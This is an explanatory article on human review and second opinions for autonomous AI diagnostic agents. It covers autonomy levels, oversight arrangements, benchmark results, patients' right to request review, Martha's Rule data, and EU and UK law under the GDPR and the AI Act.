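# Human review and second opinions for AI agents that diagnose patients

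## What is an autonomous diagnostic agent, and what does it mean to review one?

A diagnostic agent is an AI system that gathers information about a patient over several steps and draws diagnostic conclusions from it. Older medical AI mostly worked in a single step. For example, a program estimated the probability of tuberculosis from an X-ray, or a language model named a disease from a finished case summary. An agent starts with little more than a complaint, then asks questions, chooses tests, reads the results and revises its list of possible causes until it gives a diagnosis. Some of these agents are autonomous, which means a patient or hospital can act on their output before any clinician has approved it. Human review of an autonomous agent therefore has to happen at some other point, or when someone requests it.

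*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, a July 2026 viewpoint article by Dinc and Ardic, divides an agent into four parts. Planning splits a goal such as "evaluate this patient for acute coronary syndrome" into ordered steps. Action carries out the steps, for instance by searching the patient's record. Reflection checks for missing data and contradictions, and memory carries context from one step to the next. Memory is important for review because it also carries mistakes forward.

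### One consultation, five conclusions

In a hypothetical case, a 34-year-old woman tells an agent on her phone that she has had a sharp pain in her side since yesterday. The pain gets worse when she breathes in, and she is short of breath on the stairs.

The agent takes a history, asking about fever, cough, injuries, recent travel and past illness. It never asks about medicines, so it does not learn that she started a combined contraceptive pill two months ago. The pill raises the risk of blood clots. The agent records "no risk factors for a clot", which is false even though all her answers were true.

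The agent then lists possible causes. With no risk factors on file, it ranks pleurisy (an inflamed lining of the lung) first, a strained muscle second, and pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) a distant third. It chooses a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia. The X-ray is clear, as it often is in people with a clot. The agent diagnoses viral pleurisy and recommends painkillers and a call back in a week if she feels no better.

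That makes five conclusions, and the error is in the first. Each later step is fairly sensible given the one before it. A physician who looked only at the diagnosis and the plan, with a clean X-ray on the screen, might well agree with both. Dinc and Ardic observe that failures in medical agents often come from the workflow rather than a single bad prediction: the agent stops too early, uses the wrong tool or fails to report ambiguity. A reviewer therefore has to be able to reopen any of the agent's steps, including a question it never asked. A step can also be wrong when the final diagnosis is right. For example, an unnecessary CT scan still costs money and exposes the patient to radiation.

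### Where a clinician's approval drops out

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, call a system an autonomous diagnostic agent if it meets three conditions. It analyses a particular patient's data without needing a clinician's input at the time. It produces an output, such as a diagnosis or an urgency level, that someone is meant to act on. No human has to review that output before clinical action is taken. A system falls outside the definition if a qualified clinician reviews every output and takes responsibility for it before anyone acts. The system doesn't need to work in several steps, so X-ray software that screens for tuberculosis in Tanzania can meet the definition as fully as a chatbot that takes a patient's history.

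The third condition matters most because, according to Brown and Yamoah, accountability usually falls on whoever makes the decision. A clinician who endorses an output is accountable for it, but if nobody endorses it, it becomes unclear who is. They also describe a middle category of semi-autonomous systems, whose outputs people may act on without review because the clinic is busy or short of staff, even though nobody decided to remove the approval step.

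Liu and Liu proposed a finer scale, with five levels from A0 to A4, in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (November 2026). The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from their article.

| Level | Name | Example: a blood test for clots | Does a clinician approve each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the guideline on when to use the test | There is nothing to approve |
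| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends the test for this patient | The clinician decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the order and holds it | Yes, before the order goes out |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Places the order itself, within set limits | No |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Places the order and adjusts the follow-up as results arrive | No |

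Liu and Liu call the line between levels A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. From A3 upward, the system may act without a clinician's explicit and informed authorisation for the particular case, which is required at A2 and below.

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a given workflow, not to a whole product. The same agent could be at A3 for ordering a blood count and at A2 for ordering a CT scan, and they suggest a written "automation scope of practice" that records what the system may do and under which conditions. The word "informed" in their scale also matters to anyone building an agent. A physician who releases two hundred prepared orders in an hour has explicitly authorised each one but has hardly been informed about any of them. That clinic is nominally at A2 but operates close to A3, in Brown and Yamoah's middle zone.

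The scale is still a proposal. Liu and Liu tried it on documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same system the same level. They also treat higher autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may be the right level to stay at.

### Four arrangements that people confuse

"Human in the loop" can refer to at least four arrangements, some of which would protect the woman with the pain in her side much better than others.

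Sign-off means that a clinician approves a conclusion before it reaches the patient or takes effect. A physician would read the history and the diagnosis of "viral pleurisy", then release the diagnosis or hold it back. An agent that needs sign-off for every conclusion is not autonomous, and a clinician has to spend time on every case, including the great majority in which the agent made no mistake.

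Under escalation by trigger, a rule sends the case to a clinician without anyone asking. For example, the rule might send any adult with both chest pain and breathlessness to a physician. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose a related design in which defined criteria determine whether the AI acts alone on a case or only supports the clinician. A trigger can use only the facts the agent has collected. A rule based on risk factors for clots would not have fired for this patient, because the agent had recorded none.

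Review on request happens when someone doubts the agent's conclusion and asks for it to be checked. That person might be the patient, her sister, or a pharmacist who sees the contraceptive pill on her record while selling her the painkillers. These requests can catch errors that no rule anticipated. However, they depend on someone knowing that the agent has reached a conclusion and having a reason to doubt it, and a patient who has just received a reassuring answer has little reason to.

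In retrospective review, a clinician checks all or a sample of the agent's conclusions after they have taken effect. If the check happens the next morning, a phone call may still help the patient, but a check three months later can only help other patients. An operator of an autonomous agent still needs retrospective review because it is the only one of these arrangements that can find errors in cases where no trigger fired and nobody complained.

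An operator can combine all four and use different ones for different steps. None of them guarantees a second opinion in the strict sense, which is an assessment made without any influence from the first. The physician may open the case and see the agent's diagnosis, such as "viral pleurisy", before forming their own.

### How capable the agents are

On the published tests, diagnostic agents are usually right, and more often right than the doctors who took the same tests. This makes it harder to argue for human sign-off on everything they do.

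Microsoft built both a diagnostic agent and a test for it. For the test, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into stepwise exercises. The player, a human or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player specifically requests it. For example, the player must order a "complete blood count" rather than "blood work".

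Players often ordered tests that the real patient had never had. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available", which revealed that the player was on the wrong track. The designers changed it to invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians then checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

Another model, the Judge, scores the final answer against the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as under the published diagnosis. The test also adds up the cost of each case, at 300 dollars per physician visit plus an estimated price for each investigation, so that ordering every investigation shows up as a high cost.

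Microsoft's agent, MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second picks up to three tests per round, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's reasoning for consistency. After debating, they agree on whether to ask questions, order tests or make a diagnosis. Their agreement can't replace an independent opinion because all five run on the same model.

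In the 2025 preprint, MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3 model reached 79.9% accuracy at an average of $2,397 per case, and 85.5% at $7,184 in its most accurate setting. The physicians scored 20% at $2,963. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that they were 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain. But o3 on its own, with a minimal prompt, scored 78.6% at $7,850. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the underlying model, and the simulated panel mainly reduced the cost.

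*Science* published a later version on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO scored 83% on the journal cases, against 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for those who could not, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, the agent scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The 36% is the fairer comparison for the journal cases, since doctors do look things up. The agent's lead was smaller on the typical cases, at about 1.7 times the doctors' score compared with 2.3 times on the journal cases. Microsoft compared the agent with individual physicians, whereas a hospital would often send a baffling patient to specialists.

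AIDOC, the agent described in Kather's *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (*Nature*, 2026), covers more of the hospital's work. It takes a history, orders tests, prescribes medicines and arranges admission inside a simulated patient record system. The version of the paper first submitted to the journal used 574 emergency encounters from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, covering eight conditions such as appendicitis and pneumonia. AIDOC diagnosed more accurately than six physicians who worked through 311 of the same cases. It also requested 51.1% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, while the physicians requested 34.6%.

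The journal's referees strongly criticized that first version, and their objections show how to read such scores. Four of the six physicians were residents, doctors still in training, and none was a board-certified emergency physician. Ordering more blood tests could reflect thoroughness or over-testing. AIDOC matched 94.6% of patients' existing medicines and the physicians matched 5.1%, largely because the scoring gave no credit to a doctor who wrote "continue home meds", which is a normal instruction.

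Evidence from real patients' records supports the same conclusion, though it concerns a single model rather than an agent. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses of emergency patients at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The researchers supplied the information, so the model did not have to decide what to ask.

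### What simulated cases leave out

"No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). He was criticising multiple-choice tests, but part of his complaint also applies to stepwise ones. AIDOC's simulated patient answered strictly from the documented history, which a clinician had already taken from a real person and tidied up, so the simulated patient never forgot a medicine or misunderstood a question. The physical examination findings were also looked up in the record. One referee suggested using human actors, as Google had done to test its AMIE systems.

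Tests are too helpful in these simulations. AIDOC received "N/A" for any test that the real patient had not had, the same clue that Microsoft's team removed. The Gatekeeper avoids that clue by inventing results, but it already has the diagnosis and its results fit the rest of the case, so they probably mislead less often than real ones. AIDOC's simulation also had no delays or shortages, and its builders excluded patients with ambiguous diagnoses, for whom review would matter most.

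These tests also leave out people with nothing seriously wrong. Every AIDOC patient had one of the eight conditions and needed admission, and every journal case ended in a diagnosis worth publishing. Such tests can measure something like sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test or reader flags. They provide very little information about specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test or reader clears. How much each figure matters depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose an agent checks for pulmonary embolism with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (all the numbers here are invented), and two services use it on 1,000 patients each.

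| Out of 1,000 patients | Hospital clinic, prevalence 20% | Phone service, prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 1 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Healthy and cleared | 720 | 891 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 69% | 8% |

The same agent appears in both columns and is right 90% of the time in each. In the clinic its flags are usually correct, but on the phone service eleven out of twelve are false alarms. A program that cleared every caller would be right 99% of the time on the phone service but would miss everyone who had the condition. Reviewers who saw only the flagged callers would read 108 cases to confirm nine, and they would not see the one missed patient, who would be among the 892 people the agent had told not to worry.

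Microsoft's next study is to move to a hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, where patients are to talk to MAI-DxO directly while physicians assess them independently, EconoTimes reported. The Express Tribune described the task as triage in emergency department waiting rooms, where many people turn out to have nothing serious.

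## Who should be able to ask for a review, and do people ask?

Most people in an emergency waiting room who are told they have nothing serious can safely believe it. Letting anyone who doubts the agent's diagnosis ask for a human review is one way to find the few who can't. The patient is the obvious person to ask for one, but relatives, clinicians, nurses and pharmacists may each have information that the agent lacks.

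### What each person knows

The woman with the pain in her side knows that she started a contraceptive pill two months ago, but not that it matters. If the agent shows her only "viral pleurisy", she has nothing to object to. If it also shows her the facts it relied on, she can see that they don't include any medicines. She will also be the first to know if the pain changes overnight, while the agent's conclusion is still based on the answers she gave the day before.

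A relative who knows what a patient is normally like may notice a change that the patient understates. For example, a woman might say she is "a bit breathless", while her sister notices that she usually runs for the bus but now stops halfway up the stairs. Relatives can also speak for people who can't speak for themselves, such as small children or someone who is confused. Confidentiality complicates this, but an operator can accept a relative's concern without disclosing anything from the record.

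A treating clinician can examine the patient and feel a swollen calf, which might point to a clot in the leg and which an agent on a phone cannot feel. The agent may also never have seen the letters from the patient's last hospital stay. A clinician is also more likely to notice when a diagnosis leaves a symptom unexplained.

Nurses and pharmacists usually have no formal responsibility for the diagnosis, so people designing a review process can easily forget them. A nurse may see the same patient several times in a day and notice a change that a single consultation would miss. A pharmacist may see which medicines the patient actually collects, which is the missing fact in this patient's case. Nurses and pharmacists need their own way to request a review, as pharmacists have in Utah's pilots, because otherwise they can only advise the patient to complain.

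### The case for a patient's right

All of this makes it useful for an operator to accept requests. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, make the stronger claim that patients have a right to a second opinion when AI takes part in their diagnosis. They mean a positive right, so the health service would have to provide the second opinion, not just leave patients free to look for one themselves.

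Their argument has five premises:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
2. AI will inevitably harm some people through inaccurate and biased decisions.
3. Competing rights, such as the right to consent or to refuse AI altogether, protect people less effectively than a second opinion would.
4. A right to a second opinion is an effective protection against some of this harm.
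5. There are no compelling reasons against introducing the right.

The second premise doesn't depend on AI being worse than doctors. A perfectly accurate system would need to account for every relevant factor, learn from immense amounts of accurate data, and receive complete and correct information about each patient. Ploug and Holm also think it is ethical to start using a system once it is at least as good as the average physician, and at that point it will still misdiagnose people. The high scores of recent agents are consistent with this premise. MAI-DxO, for example, scored around 80%, so it was still wrong in about one case in five.

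In the third and most distinctive premise, Ploug and Holm argue that a patient who refuses an AI diagnosis because she worries about errors avoids the consequences of an error but has no way to correct it. She also loses whatever the AI does better than a doctor. As the systems improve, she gives up more by refusing, so people will tend to accept without much thought, as they already do out of habit to get a service they want. If the woman on her phone refused the agent, she might get no assessment until Monday. With a right to a second opinion, she can take the quick answer and still challenge it.

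Ploug and Holm offer several reasons for limiting the right to a review to diagnoses made by AI, even though doctors make mistakes too. A physician can explain a diagnosis to suit the particular patient, while many AI systems cannot. Physicians who work with AI may come to rely on it too much (automation bias) or lose their own skills, so they may no longer provide an independent check. AI errors are also systematic. A "locked" model, which does not change after release, gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same data, whereas a doctor who is asked to think again sometimes changes her mind.

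The point about explanation is the most dated, because an agent built on a language model can answer follow-up questions in plain words, although a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right. The point about systematic errors holds up better. A language model can give different answers on different runs, but a second run would start from the same record, which would still contain "no risk factors for a clot".

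The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument. A right protects only those who use it, and whether patients will use this one is an empirical question. Ploug and Holm acknowledge a similar point, writing that only empirical studies can settle whether patients would hold on to the right as the benefits of AI grow.

### Cost, delay and resources

Second opinions cost money, and Ploug and Holm discuss who should pay. They argue that where patients can already get a second opinion from a physician free or at little cost, the health service should offer the same for AI diagnoses. Elsewhere, insurers and other payers would need criteria for when to cover one, such as how much the decision matters for treatment and how likely the AI system is to be wrong. They also suggest that another, independent AI could give the opinion for less than a physician would charge.

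A related worry is that second opinions take physicians' time away from other patients, even when the original diagnosis was sound. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply to an earlier article by Ploug and Holm, accepts that patients may refuse AI but would limit the right where it costs too much or would deprive others of adequate care. Those limits make as much sense for second opinions. How serious the problem is depends on how many people ask, and the evidence below suggests that few do.

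Delay is harder to answer. Ploug and Holm note that patients can currently get a second opinion only for non-urgent care, because another physician needs time to read the notes and perhaps repeat the examination. For a possible clot in the lung, a second opinion that arrives days later is useless. Yet automation bias is more likely under time pressure, so urgent cases are among those where an independent check would be most valuable. Ploug and Holm conclude that urgent care needs a different approach but don't specify one.

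One way round this is to split the request in two. A clinician could call back within minutes to decide only whether the patient needs to be seen tonight, and the full second opinion could follow later. The first step is much closer to a hospital's emergency call system than to a second opinion, which is one reason hospital data are relevant.

### What a patient needs to know in order to object

An earlier article, *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020), sets out what patients would need to challenge a diagnosis effectively. Ploug and Holm argue that a right to say "I disagree" is empty on its own, and that a patient also needs information about four aspects of the diagnosis, which they break down into thirteen items. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the hypothetical woman with the pain in her side.

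| Dimension | Information the patient can ask for | What it might reveal in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | The types of personal data used, and where they came from | The agent used her answers and one X-ray, and never opened her prescription record |
| Bias | The training data, who labelled them, and which tests for bias the system has undergone | Whether anyone tested the agent on women of her age |
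| Performance | How accurate the system is, how its developers tested it, the key facts behind this diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would lead to a reconsideration | Pulmonary embolism was third on the list, and the agent ranked it low because it had recorded no risk factors |
| Division of labour | What the AI did, what health professionals did, and who is responsible | No clinician had looked at her case |

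Ploug and Holm don't expect a clinic to give all thirteen items to every patient, since most people will never want them. The clinic has to be able to produce them when someone objects, and it has to train staff to explain them. In every case, it has to tell the patient that an AI gave advice on the diagnosis. The scheme's technical demands are fairly modest. Nobody has to be able to retrace every calculation inside the model, so developers don't have to give up accuracy for a simpler system.

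The scheme has limits when applied to a diagnostic agent. Ploug and Holm assumed a single decision and a health professional on hand to explain it, but an autonomous agent reaches several conclusions in a row and has to give the notice itself. A list of the data it used also leaves out any question it never asked, so the patient can notice the gap only if the agent shows her something like "medicines: not asked".

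Some of the thirteen items are much more useful than others to a patient deciding whether to object. Few people could do much with a description of the training data, but a patient who is told "We also considered a blood clot, and we would reconsider if you were taking any hormones" can quickly check whether that applies to her.

### Three deployments with no route for patients

The rights that Ploug and Holm describe are proposals, and patients in some places already receive AI diagnoses without them. Brown and Yamoah examined three cases in sub-Saharan Africa and found no formal way for patients to request a human check in any of them.

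In Tanzania, clinics screen people for tuberculosis with software such as CAD4TB, which scores chest X-rays. In an early validation study there, it had an AUC of 0.84, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis higher than a randomly chosen person without it 84% of the time. It is meant for places where nobody is trained to read an X-ray. Brown and Yamoah report that patients do not learn that software has read their X-ray or how often it errs, and that they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. This matters most for people the software wrongly clears. People it wrongly flags get further tests, which may reveal the mistake, but a person with active tuberculosis who is sent home can go on infecting others.

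In Zambia, a team validated a deep-learning system that looks for eye damage from diabetes, which then went into clinical use. Another study, at three health facilities between 2021 and 2023, found that AI could match radiologists at reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis. According to Brown and Yamoah, neither these studies nor the later deployment documents address whether patients knew about the AI or could ask a human to check its output.

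In Ghana, mobile network operators and digital health companies offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and assess the risk or recommend a referral. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the woman on her phone. For some users the chatbot is their first contact with any health service, and they may decide whether to go to a clinic at all based on its answer. No clinician takes part in the exchange, so the user has nobody to ask whether the answer is right.

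Brown and Yamoah worked from published documents, without interviewing patients or visiting clinics, and they present their proposals as hypotheses for others to test. They found no formal route to a review in those documents. A nurse in a Tanzanian clinic may well look at an X-ray again when a coughing patient protests, but the finding is still serious because an informal favour depends on who is on duty.

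Brown and Yamoah propose that no agent's output should be final and unreviewable. Before buying an agent, a health system should ask whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it. But clinics bought these systems because they had no one to read the X-rays. A right to human review means little there unless someone also provides a reviewer, perhaps a radiologist in another city who reads only the contested images. Brown and Yamoah call for research on whether this kind of review is feasible in poorly resourced facilities.

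### England's experiment with asking

The best recent figures on whether people ask for a review come from English hospitals. This evidence is indirect because it concerns patients getting worse on a ward under human care, without AI diagnosis, but the process is very similar to review on request.

Martha's Rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021. It lets patients, relatives and staff call for a rapid review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Hospitals advertise this option, and staff should also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026.

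| Who called | Calls | Share of all calls | Share of their calls that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives and carers | 9,682 | 72% | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 14% | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 14% | 60% |

Calls from staff were much more likely to concern deterioration than calls from relatives or patients. Even so, accepting requests only from professionals would be a mistake, even for an operator short of reviewers. Relatives made so many more calls that they account for 2,814 of the 4,336 that did concern deterioration, or about 65%. Some patients also have only their relatives to speak for them. None of the 323 deterioration calls about people aged 18 or under came from the patient.

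Of the deterioration calls, 13% led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and another 45% led to some other change in treatment. In the remaining 42%, the reviewing team gave advice without changing the patient's care. Of all calls, a little under one in five led to a change in care for a deteriorating patient. Among the calls that were not about deterioration, more than 3,300 raised other clinical concerns, such as a delayed investigation or a problem with medication, and a similar number were about poor communication.

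The most relevant finding for diagnostic agents is that callers often noticed something that the rule for triggering a review did not measure. English hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature and prompt a review when the total is high enough. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 1,248 of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

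NHS England warns against using these numbers to statistically compare ways of detecting deterioration. There is also no control group, so nobody knows how many of these patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later without a call. *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports that a three-year national research programme began in July 2026. Until the programme publishes its results, it is reasonable to conclude that requests find cases a scoring rule misses, but too early to say how many lives this saves.

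By July 2026 the scheme had received more than 19,000 calls, Healthcare Today reports, and July set a monthly record of 1,678. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month, so that is roughly one call for every 900 admissions, though the comparison is imprecise because not every ward has introduced the scheme. The feared surge in requests has not happened. In a pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts between September 2025 and March 2026, people made 69 calls, or about ten per trust. The trusts needed no additional clinical staff, and some of the calls led to urgent surgery or intensive care.

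These numbers resolve much of the objection about resources, but they are also a reason to worry about relying on requests as the main protection. Only about one person in three is familiar with Martha's Rule, according to The Independent's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026), even though it has national publicity and a dedicated phone number. The low call rate probably reflects both patients who had no reason to call and patients who had one but didn't know that they could.

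### When people do ask, the answer often changes

Research on ordinary second opinions is closer to the subject because it concerns diagnosis, although a physician gave the first opinion. In *Patient-Initiated Second Opinions*, Payne, Singh, Meyer and colleagues (2014) reviewed the published studies and found that a second opinion usually confirmed the first. The share that brought a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis ranged from 10% to 62% across the studies, too widely for an average to mean much. Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015) described a large American programme with 6,791 patients, in which the second opinion changed the diagnosis in about 15% of cases and the treatment in about 37%.

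An agent's operator should not expect the same percentages. People who seek a second opinion tend to have a serious or puzzling condition and some reason for doubt, so their first diagnoses are probably wrong more often than average. When the second physician changes a diagnosis, the new one may also be wrong, and these programmes seldom establish who was right.

Data on insurance appeals cover many more cases but are weaker evidence, because these appeals concern whether an insurer will pay for care, not what is wrong with the patient. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's traditional Medicare programme for older and disabled people, often require approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, these plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the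 denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed their decision in 81.7% of those appeals.

That works out at roughly 370,000 appeals and 300,000 reversals, with about 2.8 million denials that nobody challenged. The share of unchallenged denials that were mistakes is probably lower than 82%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends a missing document. But if just a quarter of the unchallenged denials would have been reversed on appeal, that would be about 700,000 decisions, more than twice as many as were reversed.

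Since January 2026 the US government has also been testing AI in approvals for traditional Medicare, in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a financial reason to refuse requests. As a safeguard, a licensed clinician has to make any decision to deny payment, so the safeguard covers the decisions that the companies have a reason to get wrong. This too is indirect evidence, and it concerns how a review route is designed rather than how many people use it.

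The dangerous answer from a diagnostic agent is often the one the patient wants to hear. When an insurer refuses to pay for an operation, both the patient and her surgeon know that the decision went against her. If only about one in nine people challenges a refusal that leaves them without treatment, an operator should expect even fewer to challenge false reassurance.

### Who does not ask, and what could help

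When few people ask for a review, some patients are less protected than others. The most obvious are those who don't know that an AI made the assessment, or that someone would check it if they asked. Others cannot ask for themselves and have no relative nearby to ask for them. Agents on phones may make this worse, because people often use them alone.

It is less clear whether poorer people ask for fewer reviews, and in England they seem to ask for more. According to NHS England, the most deprived fifth of areas account for 25.8% of deterioration calls but only 21.3% of hospital care episodes, while the least deprived fifth account for 14.5% of calls and 18.2% of episodes. Patients from poorer areas may deteriorate more often, so this doesn't prove that they find it equally easy to call. Patients in the "other ethnic groups" category, however, account for 2.0% of calls and 2.9% of episodes,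 a small but statistically significant gap. An operator should break down its own review requests by deprivation and ethnicity, because these patterns are hard to guess.

Patients first need to be told that they can ask for a review, because every other feature of the route depends on it. The notice should appear next to the conclusion, in the patient's own language, and not in terms and conditions that she accepted a month ago. It could read, "An AI system made this assessment from your answers. No clinician has checked it. If anything looks wrong or missing, press here and a clinician will look at it." Brown and Yamoah suggest that where many people can't read easily, a health worker could say this aloud or a phone could show a simple visual sign.

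Requesting a review should take one step. A patient should not have to name the faulty conclusion or give a medical reason, because she often can't. Saying "I'm still worried" should be enough to start a review, and the reviewer can then ask for details. The same button or phone number should work for her sister or pharmacist.

A review should also be free, since a fee would put off the people least able to pay, including some who are seriously ill. Asking for one should carry no penalty, so the patient should keep her place in the queue, her painkillers and her follow-up call while she waits, and nobody should mark her record as "difficult". Researchers have not yet compared these features in a trial with a diagnostic agent, so the case for them rests on common sense and experience with related systems.

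The daily question in Martha's Rule suggests also going to the patient instead of waiting for her to come forward. Staff had asked it in 1,854 of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026, and the answer was the reason for 448 of them. Four-fifths of those 448 calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. An agent could do something similar the next morning by asking the woman whether she feels better or worse, showing her the facts it relied on, and offering a review in the same message. She might then mention the pill, or only say that the stairs are harder than yesterday.

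## What does the law require?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law probably entitles a patient to human intervention on request, even if the operator never offers a review. It doesn't guarantee that the intervention will be quick or come from a doctor. The EU's newer AI Act gives the patient little more. The United States has no general federal rule entitling patients to a review, and the state laws that come closest mostly concern insurance or access to services.

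### Article 22 of the GDPR

A patient's strongest right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which was not written with diagnostic agents in mind. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the patient can obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. She makes the request to the "controller", which here is probably the company or clinic that runs the agent.

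Stricter conditions apply to health data. The controller needs either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law, with suitable safeguards in both cases. A phone app will normally ask for consent, and a patient who gives it has the right to human intervention. A public health service might rely on a statute instead. In that case, Article 22 does not require the safeguards to include human intervention, although the regulation's preamble mentions it.

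Article 22 probably covers a diagnosis if two conditions are met. The first is that the diagnosis amounts to a decision with a significant effect. Guidance from European data protection authorities gives decisions about access to health services as an example, and an agent that tells a woman with a possible clot to take painkillers and wait a week has in effect decided that she will not see a doctor. A conclusion such as "no risk factors for a clot" is much harder to call a decision, so she can probably contest the final advice but not each of the five conclusions separately.

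The second condition is that no human took a real part in the decision. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the bank receiving it drew strongly on it. By analogy, a clinic whose physicians release the agent's diagnoses almost unread might be making automated decisions. But if a physician properly considered the case before approving the diagnosis, the patient's right to human intervention no longer applies, even if the agent influenced the physician.

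The right also has practical limits. It belongs to the patient, so her sister or pharmacist can use it only on her behalf. Under the authorities' guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, but Article 22 doesn't require the reviewer to be a clinician. The controller must respond without undue delay and within one month, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. A patient with a clot in her lung could die before the controller has to respond.

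Article 22 may also change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

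### The AI Act: oversight, but little to ask for

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Most diagnostic software is high-risk under Annex I, which covers AI in products such as medical devices if an independent body has to assess the product before sale. A lawyer told Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, that in practice this means roughly Class IIa devices and above. A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, a list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but diagnosis as such is not on that list.

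Article 14 requires the maker of any high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, stop the system, and disregard, override or reverse an output. The Act doesn't require anyone to confirm each diagnosis, though it does require this for matches made by remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control.

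Article 26 applies to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. A hospital that deploys a diagnostic agent must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the agent, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties could improve a review that a patient requests, but neither article gives patients the right to request one. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is being used on them, but only if the system falls under Annex III. Under Article 50, a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI unless this is obvious. This helps the woman on her phone more than someone whose X-ray is analysed by software.

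Article 86 is the only article of the EU AI Act that gives patients something to ask for. A patient can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers only systems listed in Annex III, and it does not give her a right to have the decision reviewed.

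The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classes a public authority's system as high-risk under Annex III if it decides who is eligible for an invitation to preventive screening, such as a mammogram. Software that reads the mammogram is normally a medical device under Annex I. Because Article 86 covers Annex III systems but not Annex I ones, a woman could use it to ask why she was not invited, but not why the software cleared her scan. She may still have a right under the GDPR to information about the logic of a solely automated decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no such right.

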